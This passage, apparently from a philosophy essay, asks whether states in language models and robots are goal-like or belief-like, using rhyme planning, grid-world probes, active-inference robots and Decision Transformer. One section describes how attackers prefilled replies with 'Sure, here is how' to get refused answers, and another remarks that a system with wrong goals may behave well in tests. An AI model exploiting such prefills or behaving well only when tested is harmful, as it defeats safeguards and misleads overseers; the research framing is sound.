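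In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran a stricter test using simpler sentences. Five Qwen-3 models completed sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "a" or "an" before "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently, although the smaller ones also had features that promoted the right answer. Under the strict definition in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a model plans only if its representation of the later word helps cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard, since removing the features for "accountant" changes the "an".

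Even so, the feature might represent the model's belief that such a person is an accountant, as well as its plan to write the word. The two have different effects only when the model should write something other than what it believes. If a researcher asked for a deliberately wrong answer, a representation of the belief could remain active, but the model should replace its plan to write "accountant" with a plan to write "baker" or "engineer".

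### Williams's verdict

Williams calls his result mixed in the abstract of his paper on PhilPeople. In the interview, he says that the evidence for distance in time and abstraction is fairly strong, although both have limits. Friedman and Duede report that the content can concern text at least ten tokens ahead, a far shorter range than that of long-term human planning. The best evidence for planning comes from the rhymes, where a representation like "rhymes with 'it'" activates candidate words, much as a person with a goal considers ways to achieve it.

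He thinks the states partly have a directive function. They have the right effects, but on history-based theories of function, guiding the model's writing may be only a side effect of learning to predict text, unless later training rewarded the model for what it wrote.

Commitment is the weakest point, because the model makes one ending more likely without fixing it. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" are both active and both influence what follows. The model's final output is a probability for each possible token, and a separate step picks one at random using those probabilities. Williams says that if the model wrote the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with something else the other three.

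Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open. Someone with a sensible plan B may carry out plan A in a way that makes it easy to switch. This is a fair point about the middle of the line, where the model could be choosing words that suit either ending. It is less convincing about the random choice at the end, since a person who has settled on plan A doesn't normally switch to plan B for no reason. The lack of commitment matters little for direction of fit, because two competing pulls towards different endings could both be goal-like, as competing desires are.

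### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on navigating square grids. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of wall, from an open room to a maze. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They used an algorithm to find the shortest paths, so they could check whether each of the model's moves was optimal.

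The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence of a consistent goal, because a habit such as preferring to move right would have helped on some versions and hurt on others.

Keys also interfered with this aim on grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key.

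To see what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The probes recovered walls poorly but placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. After the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy for the whole map fell from about 75% to 60%.

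They then checked whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its own map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many failures came from a false belief about the layout rather than from not pursuing the goal. But some of this agreement would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Also, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. In those cases, the model apparently had better information than the probe could extract.

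Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain a little information about a route. The researchers took the correct labels from the agent's later moves, so this probe, like the Sokoban probes, can't distinguish a plan from a forecast.

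The study's interventions don't settle whether the representations guide the model's actions. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal on both. They copied activations from one run to the other and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer.

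Neither of the successful edits isolates a goal. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, so the model will act on the new information. Replacing every layer just before the answer may copy over a move the model has already chosen, which would make the edited state more like a trigger than a goal. The failed edits are also inconclusive, because the information may be spread across many layers.

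A successful edit to the model's representation of the goal square's location would not show whether that representation is belief-like or goal-like, because it could simply record where the square is. To test this, a researcher could keep the grid the same and change the instruction from "reach the goal square" to "stay as far from it as possible". A record of the square's location should remain after the change, but any state that represents the square as the destination should disappear.

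### Reading attitudes or watching behaviour

These results bear on a dispute about how to find out what a model believes and wants. Chalmers hopes that interpretability will eventually produce a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes and their contents. An entry might record that the model judges a bridge to be unsafe or has the goal of winning a game. The log would also have to distinguish the model's own goals from its descriptions of other people's.

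Friedman and Duede object to this project's usual method, which they describe as listing the features of belief, desire and intention, finding an internal state, and seeing which list it satisfies. They argue that a state may satisfy a list in the few situations that researchers have tested and behave quite differently elsewhere. Their example is research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields and adjust those fields to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had studied this response in detail by applying signals to the whole fish. When they later watched the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and then discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed.

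Two of the results above support this objection. Function vectors depend on the format of the question, which testing a single format would not reveal. And a rhyme that a probe can read at the line break usually has no effect there. Friedman and Duede recommend studying a model's behavior across varied instructions, prompts, tools and available context before making any claims about its internal states.

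Defenders of looking inside can answer that behavioural evidence also has gaps. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B both write rhyming couplets, but they store and use the rhyme in different places, and no number of ordinary couplets would reveal this difference. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we have perfect access to the insides of language models, but much less behavioural evidence about them than about people. A system with the wrong goals may also have a reason to behave well in tests.

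Friedman and Duede could reply that if an internal difference between two models matters, it will affect their behaviour in some situation, which researchers should look for. Perhaps Llama would lose the rhyme if the first line dropped out of its context window halfway through the second, while Gemma would keep it. But researchers would think of this test only after learning where each model stores the rhyme. In practice, they use internal evidence to choose which situations to test, and behaviour in those situations to learn what the internal states do. Friedman and Duede don't deny that such work is valuable, only that it matters most.

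Their objection applies less to the direction-of-fit test than to the method they describe, because the test doesn't require a state to satisfy exactly one list. A function vector can be belief-like with respect to the examples in a prompt and goal-like with respect to the next word. But the objection applies to how researchers have run the test so far, which is by editing features in couplets and word pairs. A result from couplets is little evidence of what the same features do when a model is writing code or sending emails.

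Shea asks what a system needs besides goal representations to count as an agent. If we attribute goals only on the basis of patterns in behaviour, any system with goals must already behave fairly coherently. But if goals are real internal states, a system could have many that conflict, as in Shea's example of wanting both to eat everything at a buffet and to keep his friends' respect. An agent has to weigh such goals in a reasonably stable way. If it favours one goal now and the other a moment later, it undoes its own work, however good it is at pursuing each.

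He therefore argues that accounts of agency based on representations should include mechanisms that produce some unity of purpose. Unity is a matter of degree, and he accepts that people are often incoherent. He adds that more sophisticated systems have a greater need for these mechanisms, because a system with more ways of choosing actions has more ways to choose actions that conflict.

One could object that a single goal-like state may be dangerous whether or not the whole system is an agent. If something in GPT-OSS-20B pulls it towards keys, that is a problem for anyone relying on it to reach the goal square. Shea's argument is compatible with this, since it concerns agents and not the content of individual states. But it does limit what one can predict from finding such a state. If a system balances its goals consistently, knowing the strength of its goal to get keys would tell us roughly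 how far it will go out of its way to get one. Without that consistency, the same state might outweigh the system's other goals on one grid but not on the next.

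## Predictions that bring about what they predict

The action side of the test is whether a state brings about what it represents, but some predictions do this too. A handshaking robot, for example, starts with an expectation of how firm the grip will be and compares it with the grip it feels. One parameter determines how the robot responds to a difference. At one extreme it revises its expectation and its hand goes limp, and at the other it keeps the expectation and squeezes harder.

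Suppose that the robot expects a grip of 10, in arbitrary units, and feels a grip of 4. It gives the expectation a weight wₑ and the feeling a weight wₛ, and combines them:

estimate = (wₑ × 10 + wₛ × 4) / (wₑ + wₛ)

With weights of 9 for the expectation and 1 for the feeling, the first robot's estimate is 9.4. With the weights swapped, the second robot's estimate is 4.6. These estimates exceed the felt grip by 5.4 and 0.6, so if each hand squeezes in proportion to that difference, the first robot squeezes nine times as hard as the second.

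The two robots have the same expectation and the same mechanism, so direction of fit is a matter of degree here. One way to measure the degree is to let the handshake continue. Suppose each estimate becomes the next expectation, and each squeeze closes half of the remaining difference. Expectation and grip then meet at about 8.9 in the first robot and 4.3 in the second. Changes in grip closed 82% of the original difference in the first case and 5% in the second.

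These percentages depend on the other person as well as the robot. If the felt grip stays at 4 however hard the robot squeezes, even the first robot's expectation will eventually fall to 4, losing a tenth of the remaining difference each round.

### Robots that yield or resist

In *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023) tested something similar on the humanoid robot Torobo. They trained a recurrent network on four repeating arm movements and the usual transitions between them. The network predicted the next joint angles, and the motors moved the arms towards those angles. An experimenter then held both arms and tried to push the robot from one movement into another.

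A parameter set how closely the network's running estimate had to follow its learned expectations. The experimenter needed significantly more force when the parameter was 0.1 than when it was 0.01. Above 0.1 the robot became difficult to redirect, and below 0.01 its movements became noisy. Sawada and colleagues describe the higher settings as giving the robot a stronger intention.

However, a robot can resist for other reasons. At the lowest setting, the experimenter also tried transitions that were absent from the training data. These took more force than the familiar ones, and six of 30 attempts failed. The network was bad at predicting these transitions, so its predictions kept pulling the arms elsewhere, but it had no goal of avoiding them in particular.

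A limp robot hand is equally ambiguous, because low motor stiffness makes it easy to move whether or not the robot has revised any expectation. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), people compared handshakes in which either they or the robot led. Among the handshakes that people led, the ones they preferred had an average motor stiffness of 86, compared with 130 for the ones they rejected. *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (2019) separates motor compliance from cognitive compliance, the capacity to be driven by sensory evidence. To measure direction of fit, a researcher has to record the expectation as well as the force.

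### One error, two ways to reduce it

The handshake robot is a simple case of active inference, a theory that explains both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. Active inference is part of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) sets out mathematically. According to this principle, organisms survive by avoiding conditions that are unusual for them, as a fish avoids being out of water, and they do this by minimising a quantity called free energy. Under suitable assumptions, free energy amounts to a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, the system's estimate of how reliable that signal is.

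The theory represents preferences as prior expectations. An animal that needs to be warm expects to be warm, and when it is cold, it can reduce the prediction error by moving somewhere warmer. Buckley and colleagues say that such expectations "effectively encode the organism's desires".

For the handshake, let e be the expected grip, s the felt grip and μ the estimate. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, the free energy is

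F = ½[wₑ(μ − e)² + wₛ(s − μ)²]

Perception reduces F by changing μ, and action reduces it by changing a, the motor command, which affects s:

Perception: dμ/dt = −∂F/∂μ = wₑ(e − μ) + wₛ(s − μ)

Action: da/dt = −∂F/∂a = wₛ(μ − s) × ∂s/∂a

The last factor, ∂s/∂a, is how much the felt grip rises when the hand squeezes harder. If s stays fixed, the estimate settles at the weighted average from the example. The action step then makes the hand squeeze harder as long as the estimate is above the felt grip.

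Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, used steps of this form to make the iCub robot reach for objects. But with these steps, the two handshake robots would start out pushing equally hard. The action step multiplies the remaining difference by wₛ, which gives 1 × 5.4 for the first robot and 9 × 0.6 for the second. Lowering wₛ makes the estimate move less toward the sensed value, but it also makes the robot respond less to the error that remains. The contrast between a firm hand and a limp one requires a motor gain that doesn't depend on wₛ, as in Torobo. Direction of fit therefore depends on how the error drives the motors as well as on the weights.

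The shared error can also produce movements that serve no goal. Oliver and colleagues report that their model predicted involuntary actions when the robot's senses conflicted with its movements. So an experimenter who saw the arm move to reduce an error could not conclude that the robot had a target there.

Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent whose desired temperature was 4 in a place where the temperature was 20. At first the agent could only revise its estimate of the temperature, which reduced free energy by a limited amount. Once it could also act, it moved to where the temperature was 4. The theory calls both the estimate and the desired temperature expectations, but only the estimate followed the evidence. In terms of the working definition, the estimate is like a thermostat's reading and the desired temperature is like its set point.

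### Whether predictions can replace desires

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that predictions can play the role of desires. On his view, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions, and some of those predictions bring about actions. A single construct therefore serves as both belief and desire. Supporters and critics call this picture of the mind a "desert landscape" because it has no separate goals, drives or rewards.

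The best-known objection is the dark room problem. If an agent only needs to predict its sensory input accurately, it could go into a dark room, predict darkness and stay there. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that the problem is serious and that the solutions proposed within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that is literally false of the world.

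Shea (2013) suggests an answer in *Perception versus action*. Some parts of the agent might be able to reduce their errors only by acting. If an expectation about blood sugar is fixed, sitting in the dark won't remove the error as blood sugar falls, so the agent has to find food. This gets the agent out of the room, but it does so by giving the agent a goal. Shea adds that even if the difference between describing and directing is a matter of degree, a state at one end of the range still works as a goal. The handshake robots fit this view well, because changing the weights moves an expectation along the range without removing the difference between the ends.

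Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that a single state can't act as both a belief and a desire. Suppose someone's hand is by their side and they want it to be holding a mug. On the account Yon and colleagues criticise, the brain predicts that the hand is already holding the mug, and reflexes make this true. To keep the prediction from being corrected, the brain has to reduce the precision of the evidence that the hand is still by the person's side. But people can watch their hand and adjust a disturbed reach, which requires accurate information about where the hand is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of every level.

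They also cite drug addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. If wanting the drug were just a prediction, it would have to be separate from the prediction of how rewarding the drug will be, and affect action differently.

Learning what to want raises a further difficulty. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, discuss a later argument by Klein about the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make someone drink, this prediction has to survive times when the person is thirsty but has no water, even though each is evidence against it. But it should change when the person learns that the water is contaminated. Adding an exception for every such case would soon make the prediction implausibly long. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person can stop wanting the water without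 changing their other beliefs.

Clark replies that precision determines which predictions drive action. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, likewise develop the idea that some predictions have priority over others. This could explain why a prediction about food takes priority when someone is hungry. But what sets the priorities still needs explaining, and Junker and colleagues warn that the explanation can't rely on a person adjusting them at will, since that would reintroduce desire.

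They argue that newer versions of active inference have already brought it back. These versions choose between policies according to how much uncertainty each would remove and how close it would come to the agent's preferred outcomes. Two matrices, A and B, encode the agent's beliefs about its environment, and a third, C, encodes its preferred outcomes. For example, an agent might prefer seeing red but live in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, A changes until the agent expects to see blue everywhere, while C still encodes a preference for red.

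This is almost exactly the observation side of the test. C counts as goal-like, even though the theory describes its contents as prior beliefs, because the evidence that changes A does not change C.

That depends on how C is updated, though. Junker and colleagues describe simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learn to prefer whatever they observe most often, so an agent that meets obstacles more often than its goal learns to seek out obstacles. While the agent is learning, C responds to the same evidence as its beliefs and also guides its actions, so the test would give a mixed result. Putting preferences in a separate matrix doesn't make them goal-like if they change to match observations in the same way as the agent's beliefs.

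### Scores as records and as orders

In a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues, which Junker and colleagues also describe, an agent first watched a correct sequence of events without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it used its record of that sequence as a plan, acting to make its observations match what it had learned.

Some reinforcement learning methods use this change deliberately. Upside-down reinforcement learning (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2019) and Decision Transformer (2021) train a network on past runs, each labeled with its return, the total reward the agent went on to receive. The network learns to predict the agent's actions from the situation and the return. An operator then enters the return they want, such as 90, and the network outputs the actions it predicts for that return.

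In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent receives a return as an input, and the direction of fit of that input changes between training and use. During training, the input records what a run earned, so a run that earned 40 must be labeled 40. In use, the input is a target, and if the operator asks for 90 and the agent earns 40, the error is in the agent's performance. The method alternates between the two stages, so this run is then added to the training data with the label 40, much as someone might correct a shopping list afterwards to show what they bought.

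When Decision Transformer is run after training, the requested return passes much of the test for a goal. The model subtracts each reward from the request, much as a shopper crosses items off a list, so a request for 90 points becomes 80 after the model earns 10. The request stays at 80 even if evidence then shows that only 30 more points are available.

But the network may still use the number as it did in training, as evidence of what happened. Suppose that there are two routes to a reward of 100, a bridge and a tunnel, and 1,000 training runs:

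| Route | Runs | Runs that earned 100 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Tunnel | 950 | 95 | 10% |

An agent aiming at 100 should take the bridge, but 95 of the 135 runs that earned 100 took the tunnel. A network that has accurately learned the data will therefore take the tunnel 70% of the time when asked for 100. It chooses each route as often as successful runs took it, rather than choosing the route most likely to succeed.

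Setting the number to 100 still raises the success rate from 13.5% to about 31%. The number therefore works somewhat like a goal, but the success rate is well below the 80% that the bridge offers. Further training can close the gap. If the network learns only from its own latest runs and someone asks for 100 again, it will take the bridge 77% of the time, and 96% after another round. In this example, repeatedly treating the number as a record of the network's own attempts makes the number work more and more like an order.

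An experimenter can use the same comparison on other systems. A system that aims at p should prefer the means that make p more likely, even if they are unusual, whereas one that merely predicts p will tend to do whatever usually accompanies p.

### Expecting a refusal or aiming at one

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its training rewarded it for matching text that already existed, which suggests a purely mind-to-world direction of fit. The direction is less clear when the model writes, because it is then predicting its own output. Further training gives a chat model strong tendencies, such as refusing to discuss certain subjects. Such a tendency could be described as a goal that the assistant refuse, or as a very confident prediction that it will.

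The two descriptions are not equivalent, but they agree about ordinary replies. If a model gives a refusal a probability of 70%, it will refuse 70% of the time. If a researcher edits its activations and the probability rises to 95%, it will refuse 95% of the time. A model's prediction of its own next word can't be wrong the way a weather forecast can. Nearly any such prediction would therefore pass a crude version of the action side of the test, which is partly why the planned rhymes were hard to classify.

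The descriptions come apart when the model receives evidence that it won't refuse, or has a choice of ways to do so.

| What the researcher does | If the model expects a refusal | If the model aims at a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Begins the model's reply with "Sure, here is how" | It continues with an answer, as most such replies do | It turns the reply back into a refusal |
| Shows it a reliable log in which it nearly always answered this request | It becomes more likely to answer | It still refuses, and may take more care |
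| Gives it a choice between a common opening and a rare one that makes a later refusal more certain | It mostly uses the common opening | It favours the rare one |

Attackers have used the method in the first row to get answers from many chat models that would otherwise have refused. In those cases the refusal behaved more like an expectation, because it lapsed once the text suggested the model would answer. But a weak goal might lapse too. And a pure predictor will learn to expect a recovery if developers train it on replies that begin badly and then recover, so recovery is only modest evidence of a goal.

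The log is a better test because it doesn't alter the reply. Someone on a diet who reads an accurate record of their past failures should become less confident that they will resist dessert, but they can stay just as determined to resist it. The researcher would need to make clear that the earlier answers were mistakes. Otherwise the model might treat the log as permission to answer, and a change in its behaviour would show only that its goal depended on what was allowed. It would also help to ask the model separately how likely it is to refuse. If its forecast falls while its behaviour stays the same, the forecast and whatever produces the refusal can't be a single state.

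The last row applies the comparison between the bridge and the tunnel to text. The comparison matters most for a model trained by reinforcement learning, because rewarding whole replies can favour early words for what they lead to. A chat model could therefore have started by predicting refusals and come to aim at them, and most conversations would look the same.

### Intention as a belief that makes itself true

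Some philosophers think human intentions are a kind of prediction. Anscombe begins *Intention* with the difference between "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Both say what will happen, but she thinks they differ in how the speaker would justify them. Someone who expects to be sick can cite evidence, such as nausea, while someone who intends to take a walk gives a reason for walking. Anscombe also says an agent's knowledge of what they are doing is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she takes from Aquinas.

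Velleman goes further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), arguing that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that the person holds out of a desire for its fulfilment. On this view, I can decide to take a walk by coming to believe that I will, because I want to do what I expect of myself. The belief is true if I then go. The account still requires a desire, since the expectation would have no effect without one.

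Donald Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies is a problem for the view. The man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible copies, but he doubts that the pressure will reach the tenth sheet, so he has the intention without the belief. He would press harder if he saw that the ninth copy was faint, which means he is still steering towards ten copies, even if one could say that he intends only to try. For the purposes of the test, his state is therefore goal-like whatever he predicts.

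Predictions can also cause what they predict without being goals. If enough people expect a bank to fail, they will withdraw their money because of that expectation, and the withdrawals will make the bank fail. But if the government guaranteed their deposits, they would stop withdrawing money and wouldn't look for another way to make the bank fail. Checking for attempts to bring about the outcome another way separates most self-fulfilling predictions from goals, in networks as well as in people.

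Testing whether a system corrects for disturbances doesn't settle the case of the handshake robot with a weight of 9 on its expectation. The robot squeezes harder if the other person's grip weakens, so its expectation of 10 is goal-like. But the expectation also distorts the robot's estimate of the current grip. A person who wants a firmer handshake can still feel that the grip is only 4, while the robot's estimate is 9.4. If another part of the robot used that estimate to decide whether the robot was hurting someone's hand, it would get the wrong answer. An experimenter can look for this difference by checking what else in the system depends on the state. A system with separate beliefs and goals can keep an accurate estimate of the grip while it works to change it, but a system that uses a single state for both has to give up some accuracy to change the grip.
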